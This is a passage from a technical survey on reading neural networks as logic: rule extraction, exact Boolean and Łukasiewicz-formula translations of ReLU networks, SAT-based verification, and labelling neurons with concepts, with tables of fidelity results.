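| Olivetti (faces) | 0.03, 100% | 0.024, 99.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.7, 99.6% | 0.06, 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.28, 99.3% | 0.06, 98.8% |

Because the complexity scale is logarithmic, the penalty made a much larger difference than the scores suggest. With 128 inputs, a rule with a complexity of 0.7 mentions inputs about 10^27 times when written out, while a rule with a complexity of 0.06 mentions them about 220 times, roughly as many as "3 of 9". The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because each rule only decides whether an image belongs to one class. With ten digits, a rule that always answers "no" agrees with the network on about 90% of images.

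Each rule also takes its inputs from the real network rather than from other rules, which prevents errors from building up. The same neuron can have a different cut in each rule that mentions it, so the rules don't form a chain from the image to the answer. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that only the output layer usually has rules that are both simple and accurate. He suggested explaining that layer with rules and its inputs with other methods.

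### Rules from DEXiRE and NeuroLogic

DEXiRE builds a complete chain of rules from the network's inputs to its output classes. Contreras and colleagues make a copy of the network with binary hidden layers and train it further. In each layer, they look for the neurons that most often take the same value for a given class. They write Boolean rules over these neurons and discard rules that apply to too few examples of the class. They also write rules that use thresholds on inputs, such as petal width, to describe when neurons in the first hidden layer switch on. They then substitute each layer's rules into the next to get rules about the inputs alone.

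NeuroLogic reads only one layer. For each class, Geng and colleagues rank the neurons by purity, which measures how well a cut on a neuron's activation separates the class from all other inputs, and keep the best ones. Each of these neurons gives a predicate, which is true of an input when the neuron's activation reaches its cut. Each distinct pattern of true and false predicates that occurs in the class becomes an AND, called a clause. If five inputs produce the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101, the rule has three clauses. A decision tree then shortens the rule by picking out the predicates that best distinguish the classes. To explain a predicate in terms of the inputs, NeuroLogic trains another decision tree or searches for a short program that predicts when the predicate is true.

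| Method | Data | Fidelity | Size of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEXiRE | breast tumours | 90% | 4.8 conditions |
| DEXiRE | banknotes | 95% | 13.8 conditions |
| DEXiRE | diabetes | 90% | 8.4 conditions |
| DEXiRE | iris species | 95% | 4.0 conditions |
| DEXiRE | wines | 87% | 4.0 conditions |
| DEXiRE | handwritten digits | 43% to 79% | 37.6 to 44.8 conditions |
| NeuroLogic | artificial XOR data | 90.3% | 10.8 clauses of 6.8 conditions |
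| NeuroLogic | hormone receptors in breast cancer | 92.7% | 5.8 clauses of 3.7 conditions |
| NeuroLogic | two types of breast cancer | 92.0% | 3.6 clauses of 2.7 conditions |
| NeuroLogic | gamma rays and background particles | 90.8% | 6.0 clauses of 3.6 conditions |

The sizes are averages over several runs. For irises, the DEXiRE paper's text gives a fidelity of 90%, but its table gives 95%.

For the digits, discarding a few rules greatly reduced fidelity. When Contreras and colleagues discarded every rule that covered less than 60% of its class, fidelity was 43%. When they lowered the limit to 25%, fidelity was 79%, although the rules were only a fifth longer. In the binary network for breast tumours, only three of the ten neurons in the first hidden layer ever changed value, and only one of the three in the second. Since there are two possible diagnoses, the second layer may encode little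 more than the network's diagnosis.

High fidelity can also hide a weak result. In the data on two types of breast cancer, 91.3% of cases are the common type, so always predicting that type is slightly more accurate than using NeuroLogic's rules, which are right 90.7% of the time. In the XOR data, the label depends on whether exactly one of two numbers rounds to 1, so two clauses of two conditions each are enough. NeuroLogic used about eleven clauses, averaging almost seven conditions each, and its rules still disagreed with the network on one input in ten.

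Geng and colleagues then applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer trained to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. They kept 15 predicates for each emotion. Rules from the first layer classified 39% of tweets correctly, compared with 63% for the third layer and 80.58% for the sixth. The network's own accuracy was 80.59%. These figures don't measure fidelity. The sixth-layer rules and the network are each wrong on about 19.4% of tweets, so if they made their mistakes on different tweets, they would disagree on almost 39%.

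To find out what the predicates respond to, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets. If masking a word such as "sad" changed a predicate from true to false, they linked the predicate to that word. In the first two layers, the most important rule for sadness depended mainly on words such as "the" and "I", while in the last layer it depended on "sad", "lost" and "depression". A classifier based on these links had an F1 score of 0.499 for sadness, compared with 0.297 for an existing dictionary of emotional words. The higher score is still low, so the linked words probably capture only part of what the predicates respond to. Masking also changes the input rather than the predicate, so it doesn't test whether later computation depends on the predicate.

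### Translating a whole network exactly

The extracted rules above are approximations. If every neuron in a network is a threshold unit, an observer can get an exact formula for the whole network by replacing each hidden neuron with its formula until only the inputs remain. Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger, in *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, do this for neurons with values −1 and +1. An input at −1 subtracts its weight, so for a set of inputs to guarantee that a neuron is on, their combined weight must exceed the most the other inputs could subtract.

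In their example, the output neuron G has a threshold of 4 and receives inputs from C, D, E and F with weights 1, 2, 3 and 5. E and F are enough, since 3 + 5 − 1 − 2 = 5. So are C, D and F, which also give 5. The formulas for the hidden neurons, where A and B are the network's inputs, are:

- C = A or B
- D = B and not A
- E = A and not B
- F = always true

Substituting these into "(E and F) or (C and D and F)" gives "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", so the network computes XOR. Bader and colleagues show that this procedure always gives a correct formula. Their search avoids most unnecessary sets, but the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

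The case is simpler when the weights are also −1 or +1, as in a fully binarised network. Each product of a weight and an input is then +1 if the two agree and −1 if they disagree. If A of the n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is A − (n − A) = 2A − n. It reaches the threshold θ when

A ≥ (n + θ)/2.

Every neuron in such a network is therefore an M-of-N rule in which inputs with negative weights are negated. With n = 20 and θ = 2, the rule is "at least 11 of 20".

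Writing this rule as an OR of ANDs takes 167,960 ANDs, but a Boolean circuit can compute it with about a hundred gates by adding up the 20 values and comparing the total with 11. Each gate computes a simple function such as AND or NOT, and its output can feed many other gates, whereas a formula has to repeat an intermediate result each time it is used. The circuit for a whole binarised network therefore grows roughly in proportion to the network's number of connections.

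An observer can pass such a circuit to a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a list of conditions. Each gate gets its own variable and a few conditions that tie it to its inputs. In the first XOR network, for example, h2 is "x1 and x2", which becomes three conditions:

- not h2, or x1
- not h2, or x2
- h2, or not x1, or not x2

To check whether the state h1 = 0, h2 = 1 can occur, the observer adds "not h1" and "h2" to the constraints. Since h1 is "x1 or x2", "not h1" requires x1 to be false, but h2 requires x1 to be true. The solver therefore finds no input that satisfies all the constraints, which proves that the state never occurs.

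Larger questions work in the same way:

| Question | What the observer gives the solver |
|---|---|
| Can a loan application with no income get the answer "approve"? | the circuit, with income set to zero and the output set to "approve" |
| Can a change of gender alone change the answer? | two copies of the circuit with different genders, the same values for all other inputs, and different outputs |
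| Do two networks ever disagree? | both circuits, with the same inputs and different outputs |
| Can changing at most three pixels change the answer for this image? | the circuit, a different output, and a counter that limits the changed pixels to three |

The solver either finds an example or proves that none exists, so the answer covers every possible input, not just a test set. However, it can take a long time. Liu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network can ever output 1 is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so a method that was always fast would also quickly solve a huge range of problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof turns a logic puzzle, a list of clauses with up to three parts each, into a network. Each hidden neuron checks one clause, and the output neuron is on only if all the clauses are true, so any input that switches the output on solves the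 puzzle. SAT solvers are often much faster than the worst case, but this isn't guaranteed for a particular network.

Finding the share of inputs with a given answer is generally harder still, because the observer has to count examples instead of finding one. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for this is practical when each hidden layer has only a few neurons, the weights are moderately sized integers and the inputs are statistically independent. The algorithm can also calculate the probability that the output is 1 when a particular input is 1, which is a shorter but less complete description than the formula.

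A proof about a binary copy like DEXiRE's doesn't apply to the original network. The translation above also doesn't handle the continuous numbers that many binary networks keep in their first and last layers.

### Do binary transformers learn simpler algorithms?

A network built from discrete parts might also learn a more discrete method, which would be easier to read. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) tested this idea by training small one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The weights were −1 or +1 in the binary version and −1, 0 or +1 in the ternary version.

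Ordinary transformers learn this task by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, which produces regular waves in their activations and outputs. Li found the same waves in the binary and ternary networks, so they seem to have learned similar methods. The waves were noisier in the binary network, which made it harder to interpret than the ordinary one, and the ternary network was in between. Li points out that an ordinary network can copy any binary network by using the same weights, so restricting the weights doesn't add any new methods.

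The study is evidence against the idea that quantising weights produces simpler algorithms, but it covers only one small task, and Li could not determine which wave-based method the networks used. He also left the first and last layers at full precision because the networks failed to train otherwise. More importantly for reading neurons as propositions, he did not make the activations binary. A sum of continuous activations is still continuous even when every weight is −1 or +1, so these neurons were no closer to being propositions than ordinary ones.

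As Gao and colleagues point out, knowing which concept switches a neuron on isn't enough if the strength of its activation varies. The observer must also explain the strength or show that it doesn't matter. Binary activations would remove this difficulty.

Logic-gate networks replace neurons with gates. Each gate has two inputs and learns which of the 16 possible two-input Boolean functions to compute. During training it uses a weighted mixture of the 16, and afterwards it keeps the one with the largest weight. The finished network is already a circuit, so an observer can give it to a SAT solver without translation, but the gates aren't labelled with what they represent.

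More recently, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, replaced every part of two existing transformers, DistilGPT2 and the first six blocks of BERT, with logic. In the resulting circuit, each word or piece of a word has one of a limited number of states. In each block, rules move it to a new state based on its current state and the other words that the block selects. At the end, the predicates that are true contribute whole-number votes for each answer. One version of the circuit selects words by comparing integer scores, and the other uses logical rules.

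On the same collection of emotional tweets that NeuroLogic used, the results were:

| | Agreement with DistilGPT2 | Agreement with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit that selects words by score | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Circuit that selects words by rule | 58.2% | 63.3% |
| Model that adds up a score for each word piece | 65.3% | 68.7% |

The version that selects words by rule agreed with the networks less often than a simple model that ignores word order and hidden layers, partly because Li and colleagues didn't aim for maximum agreement. They fitted the circuit only to training examples that the network classified correctly, which made the circuit more accurate. But an observer who wants to explain the network's mistakes needs a circuit that reproduces them.

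Agreement also fell as they converted more of the network. They started with the last block and worked backwards. These are averages for BERT over five tasks, with selection by score:

| Blocks converted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 91.6% | 87.8% | 83.7% | 78.8% | 77.6% | 76.1% |

NeuroLogic's rules did so well on the last layer of DistilBERT partly because they replace only the final step, using activations that the transformer has already computed.

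The DistilGPT2 circuit classified the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, as "sadness", and an observer can see every vote behind that classification. One predicate added 75 votes for sadness because the word the circuit had selected, "exhausted", has a certain code, which "feel", "feeling" and "alone" share. This account of the circuit is exact, but the observer still has to guess what the four words have in common, and the circuit's classification differs from DistilGPT2's on 29% of the test tweets.

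### One rule for two different networks

An exact formula over hidden neurons has the same gap. "G is on if E and F are on, or if C, D and F are on" holds for every input to the network that Bader and colleagues analysed, but it means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what C, D, E and F stand for. In that network, this is easy to work out because each hidden neuron has a short formula in terms of A and B. In an image classifier, the corresponding formula would involve thousands of pixels, and a reader could have the exact formula and still not know what the neuron responds to.

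Fidelity compares only answers, so an extracted rule can have high fidelity without describing the hidden neurons. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik put inputs into a network and train a decision tree on its answers. Their trees have high fidelity, although the method never uses the hidden neurons. For XOR, a tree might first check A, then answer "not B" if A is 1 and "B" if A is 0. This tree has 100% fidelity to both XOR networks described above. One network has separate neurons for "A and not B" and "B and not A", which match the tree's two paths to a "yes". The other computes OR and AND and subtracts the second from the first, so none of its hidden neurons matches either path.

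Rules that use a network's own hidden neurons can still combine them differently from the network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the output layer of their MNIST network with M-of-N rules, which individually agreed with it on 99.6% of ordinary test images. On 1,000 images slightly altered to mislead the network, the network misclassified all of them, while the rules classified 376 correctly. The rules and the output layer received the same hidden activations, so they must have processed them differently on at least those 376 images.

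## Treating activations as degrees of truth

An observer can avoid choosing a cut-off by treating the activation itself as a truth value. An activation of 0.37 then means a proposition is true to degree 0.37, where 0 is completely false and 1 is completely true. The observer calculates how true the answer is from how true the premises are. This requires a logic with rules for intermediate values. The logic that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed in the 1920s fits ReLU networks best.

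### Clipped neurons as connectives

In Łukasiewicz logic, every basic connective is a single clipped ReLU neuron. The table again uses clip for the clipped ReLU function.

| Connective | Symbol | Neuron | Value when x = y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not x | ¬x | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| x or y | x ⊕ y | clip(x + y) | 1 |
| x and y | x ⊙ y | clip(x + y − 1) | 0 |
| x and not y | x ⊙ ¬y | clip(x − y) | 0 |
| if x then y | ¬x ⊕ y | clip(1 − x + y) | 1 |

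The fourth row follows from the third: replacing y with 1 − y in x + y − 1 gives x − y.

When the inputs are 0 or 1, all five rules agree with Boolean logic. At 0.5 they don't match the everyday meanings of words like "and". Joining a half-true statement to itself with "and" gives a completely false one, because this "and" adds up how far each part falls short of 1, and two shortfalls of 0.5 make 1. Logicians call this strong conjunction. Weak conjunction takes the smaller of the two values and would give 0.5.

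Some Boolean laws still hold. "x or not x" is always 1, and "x and not x" is always 0. Others fail, such as the law that "x and (y or z)" equals "(x and y) or (x and z)". If all three values are 0.5, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.

Shortfalls also add up along a chain of deductions. If x and "if x then y" are both 0.9, y is at least 0.8. After ten implications in a row, each true to degree 0.9, the conclusion can be completely false even if the starting premise is completely true.

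The XOR network with clipped neurons computes exactly

(x1 ⊕ x2) ⊙ ¬(x1 ⊙ x2).

For the noisy input (1, 0.37), this formula and the network both give 0.63, and the observer doesn't have to decide whether 0.37 counts as true. But for the input (0.5, 0.5), both give 1. Someone who translates the formula as "exactly one input is on" will find it hard to explain why that statement is completely true when both inputs are half on.

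### McNaughton's theorem

In 1951 Robert McNaughton proved which functions have a Łukasiewicz formula. Take a function f whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. Some formula computes f exactly, for every input, if and only if

- f is continuous, and
- f consists of finitely many linear pieces, each of the form m1x1 + … + mnxn + b, where m1, …, mn and b are integers.

A ReLU network with integer weights and biases meets both conditions, as long as its inputs and output stay between 0 and 1. A network with tanh neurons doesn't, because its output is curved, and most transformers don't either, because they use curved functions such as GELU. The function x/2 shows why the coefficients must be integers. It gives 0.5 when x is 1, but the connectives can only give 0 or 1 when all their inputs are 0 or 1.

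Trained weights are almost never integers, so logicians have added operations to the logic:

| Weights and biases | Operation added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | none | clip(2x − 1) = x ⊙ x |
| Fractions | division by a whole number | x/2 |
| Any real numbers | multiplication by any number from 0 to 1 | 0.73x |

*Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) proves that every ReLU network with inputs and output between 0 and 1 has an exact formula in the matching version of many-valued logic.

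Activations of hidden ReLU neurons can exceed 1, so they can't be read directly as truth values. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) allow activations of any size and rescale them linearly from a range between −k and k to the interval from 0 to 1. They prove that, apart from this rescaling, ReLU networks with fractional weights have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic. This is Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1, and the constants represent the weights and biases.

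Oddly, the rescaling gives a neuron that is off, with activation 0, a truth value of 0.5. An activation of 2 gets 0.75 if k is 4 and 0.6 if k is 10, so the degree of truth depends on the chosen range as well as on what the neuron does.

### Extracting a formula step by step

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and the output

ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm has three steps.

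1. Replace each ReLU neuron with clipped ones. ReLU(2x) can reach 2, so it becomes clip(2x) + clip(2x − 1). ReLU(2x − 1) never exceeds 1, so it becomes clip(2x − 1). The output simplifies to clip(2x) − clip(2x − 1).
2. Find a formula for each clipped neuron by reducing its weights one unit at a time. If f is the weighted sum and g is the same sum with one x taken away, then clip(f) = (clip(g) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(g + 1).
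3. Substitute the formulas into one another, following the layers of the network.

For clip(2x), g is x. Since clip(x + 1) is always 1, the formula is x ⊕ x. For clip(2x − 1), g is x − 1, which clips to 0, so the formula is (0 ⊕ x) ⊙ x, or just x ⊙ x. The output neuron subtracts one value from another, which is "a and not b". The whole network therefore computes

(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

At x = 0.7 the parts are 1 and 0.4, and the result is 0.6. The network gives 1.4 − 2 × 0.4, which is also 0.6.

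This is the XOR formula with both inputs equal to x. In Boolean logic, "exactly one of x and x is true" is a contradiction, so an observer who read the formula that way would conclude that the network always outputs 0.

### Long formulas and how to simplify them

Each reduction in step 2 uses the smaller sum twice, so it can double the formula's length. If the absolute values of a neuron's integer weights add up to m, the formula can contain up to 2^m − 1 occurrences of the neuron's inputs, which is more than a million when m is 20.

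Substitution multiplies the formula's length again. Suppose we chain s copies of the small network, feeding the output of each into the next. Since x appears four times in the formula for one copy, it appears 4^s times in the formula for the chain, or 1,024 times for five copies. A network with a single hidden layer of clipped neurons can compute the same function, but the algorithm then gives a formula whose length grows like 2^(2^(s+1)), which is about 10^19 for five copies. The deep network's formula is shorter because the algorithm can use the network's repeated structure.

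Zhang and Bölcskei tested the algorithm by generating 500 random formulas for each length from 4 to 14 and turning them into networks. The algorithm recovered formulas of almost the original length from the deep versions. This is a good check of the method, but these networks were built from formulas, and a trained network may not contain a formula that compact.

Fractional weights complicate this further. To handle clip(0.73x) with division, the algorithm splits the neuron into 100 neurons with a weight of 73 each, 27 of which are always off. With real-number multiplication, the formula is 0.73x, which is short but keeps the weight unchanged, so it doesn't help an observer who couldn't interpret a weight of 0.73.

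An observer can sometimes shorten a formula by applying the laws of the logic. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)).

Regrouping the right-hand part gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which is always 0, so the formula reduces to x ⊙ y. Deleting the corresponding branch of the network would therefore not change any output.

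Zhang and Bölcskei's main theorem is that, apart from some degenerate cases, two ReLU networks with integer weights compute the same function if and only if the laws of Łukasiewicz logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. The theorem also holds for fractional and real weights, with extra laws for division and multiplication. It relies on a result by the logician Chen Chung Chang that any two formulas with the same truth values can be derived from each other in finitely many steps. Zhang and Bölcskei compare their method to Claude Shannon's use of Boolean algebra to simplify switching circuits.

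Simplifying the formula loses information that an observer may want about the network itself. In the example, one hidden neuron computes "y and not x" and another "x and not y". The simplified formula describes the function correctly but contains neither of these. To keep the hidden neurons, the 2026 paper stores a separate formula at each neuron in a graph, and this graph determines the network uniquely.

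### A formula with side conditions

Giving each neuron its own formula also solves most of the length problem. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) does this in plain Łukasiewicz logic, without adding division. It pairs a formula with a list of side conditions that must be completely true. For example, requiring z to have the same value as ¬(z ⊕ z) means that z = 1 − 2z, so z must be 1/3. Conditions like this can produce any fraction.

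They also avoid splitting neurons. In their example, the hidden neurons are ReLU(4/3 x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1/2), which can reach 4/3 and 3/2. The 2024 algorithm would replace each with two clipped neurons, and it would replace a neuron that can reach 1,000 with 1,001. Preto and Finger divide each neuron by its maximum and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number:

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
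|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | ReLU(4/3 x1 − x2) | clip(x1 − 3/4 x2) |
| Hidden neuron 2 | ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1/2) | clip(2/3 x1 − 2/3 x2 + 1/3) |
| Output | clip(h1 + h2 + 1/2) | clip(4/3 h1 + 3/2 h2 + 1/2) |

Both networks give 5/8 for the input (1/8, 1/2). Each neuron then gets its own variable, and side conditions link the variables from layer to layer, much as a SAT solver's input has one variable per gate. The result, called a logical twin, grows only polynomially with the size of the network's description. On random networks with 500 hidden neurons, the program took less than five seconds on average.

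In the twin, a truth value is a share of the neuron's maximum. Calculating that maximum assumes that all inputs with positive weights can be 1 while all those with negative weights are 0. In deeper layers this combination may never occur, so a neuron might never come close to being "completely true".

The twin's main use is verification. An observer can use a solver to check whether any input pushes the output above a certain level, or whether small changes to an input can change the answer. Unlike a proof about a binary copy, a proof about the twin holds for the original network if the fractions match its weights. In practice the program replaces the weights with fractions of limited size, so the match is approximate. The search can also be slow, because deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula can be completely true is NP-complete. Preto and Finger say that people can't necessarily interpret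 large formulas.

### Training weights towards integers

Another option is to train a network so that its weights end up at −1, 0 or +1, which gives it a short formula without further work. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) calls this crystallisation. Suppose a clipped neuron has p weights of +1 and n weights of −1. It computes an "and" of its inputs if its bias is 1 − p, and an "or" if its bias is n. In both cases, inputs with negative weights are negated.

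Not every crystallised neuron fits this rule. The neuron clip(x + y + z − 1) has integer weights, but for inputs of 0 and 1 it computes "at least 2 of 3", which is neither an "and" nor an "or" of the inputs. Leandro's procedure tries to split such neurons into smaller ones and keeps the closest approximation it finds.

He compared three ways of training, with ten runs of each on six data sets. The Levenberg–Marquardt method uses an estimate of the error's curvature to take large steps, in the hope that the weights end up near integers. The straight-through method rounds the weights whenever the network computes an output. The penalty method penalises weights that are large or far from −1, 0 and +1. The MONK problems are artificial classification tasks about robots with features such as body shape and jacket colour.

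| Data | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Penalty | Levenberg–Marquardt runs that crystallised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

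The other two methods crystallised every time. The average accuracies are poor. On the heart data, always answering "healthy" would be right for about 60% of the test patients. Leandro also generated data from known formulas to see whether training could recover them. For "x1 and (if x3 then x6)", Levenberg–Marquardt training recovered the formula in one run out of ten.

The best result is on MONK-3, where one run reached 97.2% with the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)". Each name presumably stands for one value of that feature. Leandro attributes the remaining errors to noise in the labels, but the noise is only in the training labels. The labels follow a published rule: the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket isn't blue and the body isn't octagonal. If the formula's two features are "octagonal" and "blue", it misses only the robots with a green jacket, a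 sword and an octagonal body. These are 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%. The network learned most of the rule, and readers can easily see from the formula which part is missing.

For heart disease, Leandro highlights a formula from the penalty method that is 85.0% accurate. It can't come from the ten runs in the table, because all ten were exactly 60.0% accurate. The formula classifies a patient as ill when neither of two descriptions holds. One of them is "blood pressure isn't high, the heart trace isn't abnormal during exercise, and no major vessels are narrowed".

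A doctor could easily misread this "and". Suppose a patient scores 0.4 for blood pressure, 0.3 for the heart trace and 0.33 for narrowed vessels. A description that says all three are low is completely false, because the shortfalls add up to 1.03, but it sounds roughly true because all three scores are in the lower half of the range. The scores also depend on the data set, because a blood pressure score of 0.4 means 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest blood pressure in it.

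Leandro also proves that in a network with shortcuts around its layers, the neuron that merges a shortcut with a layer's output is an "and" or an "or" if its bias is −1 or 0. This holds even when the layer's own neurons have no exact reading, so an observer can know that the merging neuron computes "A and B" without knowing what A is.

### Networks designed around propositions

A designer can avoid these difficulties by deciding what each neuron stands for before training. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, start from a set of formulas and create one neuron for each proposition and one for each connective. Each neuron outputs a lower and an upper bound on a truth value. With a threshold of 0.8, the bounds have four main patterns:

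| Lower bound | Upper bound | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | true |
| 0 | 0.1 | false |
| 0 | 1 | unknown |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | contradiction |

A single activation of 0.5 could mean "half true" or "no idea", and the bounds separate the two.

Inference also runs in both directions between a formula and its parts. If "A or B" is at least 0.9 and A is at most 0.3, then B must be at least 0.6. This is the graded version of deducing B from "A or B" and "not A".

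Learned weights could stop a neuron from acting as its logical connective, so Riegel and colleagues restrict the weights. With weights of 1, an "or" neuron whose inputs are both 0.2 outputs 0.4, which does not count as false even though both inputs do. The neuron clip(1.5x + 1.5y − 0.4) instead outputs 0.2 for those inputs, and 0.8 when one input is 0.8 and the other is 0. It therefore acts as an "or" for all inputs that count as true or false.

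In a small test about friends who smoke, some of the rules conflicted with the facts. Training lowered the bound on "smokers get cancer" to between 0.5 and 0.6 and removed every contradiction. The network also correctly answered all 14 queries in a test about universities and proved all 25 problems selected from a large library for theorem provers. The selection excluded problems with functions or equality, which the network couldn't handle. These tests all involved reasoning from rules that people wrote, so they don't show that a network would find such propositions by itself.

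Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, use a similar design in a proof. A graph neural network gives every node in a graph a list of numbers and updates it in each layer, using the node's own numbers and the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Barceló and colleagues choose the weights so that each number is the truth value of one part of a formula. To find red nodes with a blue neighbour, for example, the network needs four numbers per node:

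- red: 1 if the node is red
- blue: 1 if the node is blue
- near blue: clip(sum of "blue" over the neighbours)
- answer: clip(red + near blue − 1)

| Node | Red | Blue | Near blue | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with two blue neighbours | 1 | 0 | clip(2) = 1 | 1 |
| Red, with one green neighbour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, with one red neighbour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To require at least three blue neighbours, the designer subtracts 2 from the sum before clipping. The clipping keeps every value at exactly 0 or 1, with no intermediate degrees of truth.

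The construction works for every formula of graded modal logic, which can describe a node's colour and how many of its neighbours satisfy another such formula. Barceló and colleagues prove that these are also the only formulas of ordinary first-order logic that this type of network can compute. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) shows that networks with bounded aggregation, which limits how far a node can count its neighbours, match the same logic exactly. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) has a similar construction with ordinary ReLU, where "not x" is ReLU(1 − x).

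These theorems establish what networks could compute with suitable weights. Barceló and colleagues also trained networks on artificial graphs and measured how accurately they classified nodes, but didn't check whether any number inside a trained network matched a part of the formula.

### What an exact formula leaves open

Every ReLU network with suitably scaled inputs and outputs has a formula, even an untrained one with random weights. Preto and Finger's tests used only random networks, and the method worked on them. The existence of a formula is therefore no evidence that training produced anything like reasoning.

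The formula establishes sufficiency, because it gives the network's output for every input. An observer who keeps one formula per neuron can also predict the effects of interventions, because setting a neuron to 0.2 by hand has the same effect as setting its variable to 0.2 in the next layer's formulas. But, as with exact Boolean formulas, the observer still has to describe what makes each neuron more or less active.

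Such a description is also harder to test with degrees than with on and off. Suppose an observer suspects that a neuron's truth value is the degree to which a message is sad. Most data sets only label messages as sad or not sad, so they can't show whether 0.6 is the right value for a message. The observer needs people to rate sadness on a scale, and those ratings must combine as the logic requires. For example, if people rate two statements as half true, they would have to rate the claim that both are true as completely false. Without such ratings, the observer has to compare the activation with a yes-or-no label, which brings back the cut-off.

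## Labelling thresholded neurons with human concepts in vision and language models

The data used to name neurons usually record only whether something is present, as in photographs with the objects marked. The observer therefore splits each neuron's activations into "on" and "off" and looks for the label that best fits the "on" inputs. Unlike the search for logical cells, this method works on any trained network, saturated or not. But it addresses only the tracking claim, and the labels are often less reliable than they look.

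### Matching a neuron to a concept by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this idea into a standard procedure for image networks. In a convolutional network, each neuron produces a map of activations, with one value for each position in the image. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a large set of images whose pixels carry labels for over a thousand concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes.
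2. For each neuron, choose the cut that only the highest 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge the neuron's map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels that reach the cut.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that the neuron and the concept share by the number that belong to at least one of them. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
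5. Give the neuron the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron is on at 20 pixels, 30 pixels show water, and 12 pixels belong to both groups. Then

IoU = 12 / (20 + 30 − 12) = 12/38 ≈ 0.32.

If another 10 pixels show a river and the neuron is on at 6 of them, "river" scores 6/24 = 0.25. The neuron gets the label "water".

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the neuron and the concept each cover 0.5% of all pixels, the neuron can pass when only 8% of its "on" pixels show the concept. That is about 15 times the rate expected by chance, so the association is real, but the neuron is usually on where the concept is absent. IoU also penalises large concepts. If the same neuron came on only inside a concept covering 5% of all pixels, its IoU would be just 0.1.

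Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each neuron most. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

They also tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. They rotated the activations of a 256-neuron layer, which replaced each neuron with such a mixture. A following layer can undo the rotation, so the network could classify images exactly as before, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual neurons to some extent in this network, although good classification did not require it.

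### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single word may be too crude for what a neuron does. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for logical formulas instead. Continuing the example, suppose 16 of the 40 water and river pixels are blue, and the neuron is on at only one of those 16:

| Formula | Pixels | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 30 | 12 | 0.32 |
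| river | 10 | 6 | 0.25 |
| water OR river | 40 | 18 | 0.43 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 24 | 17 | 0.63 |

Mu and Andreas found the last formula for a real neuron, though the numbers here are invented. Their program uses beam search. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, extends each of those with one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

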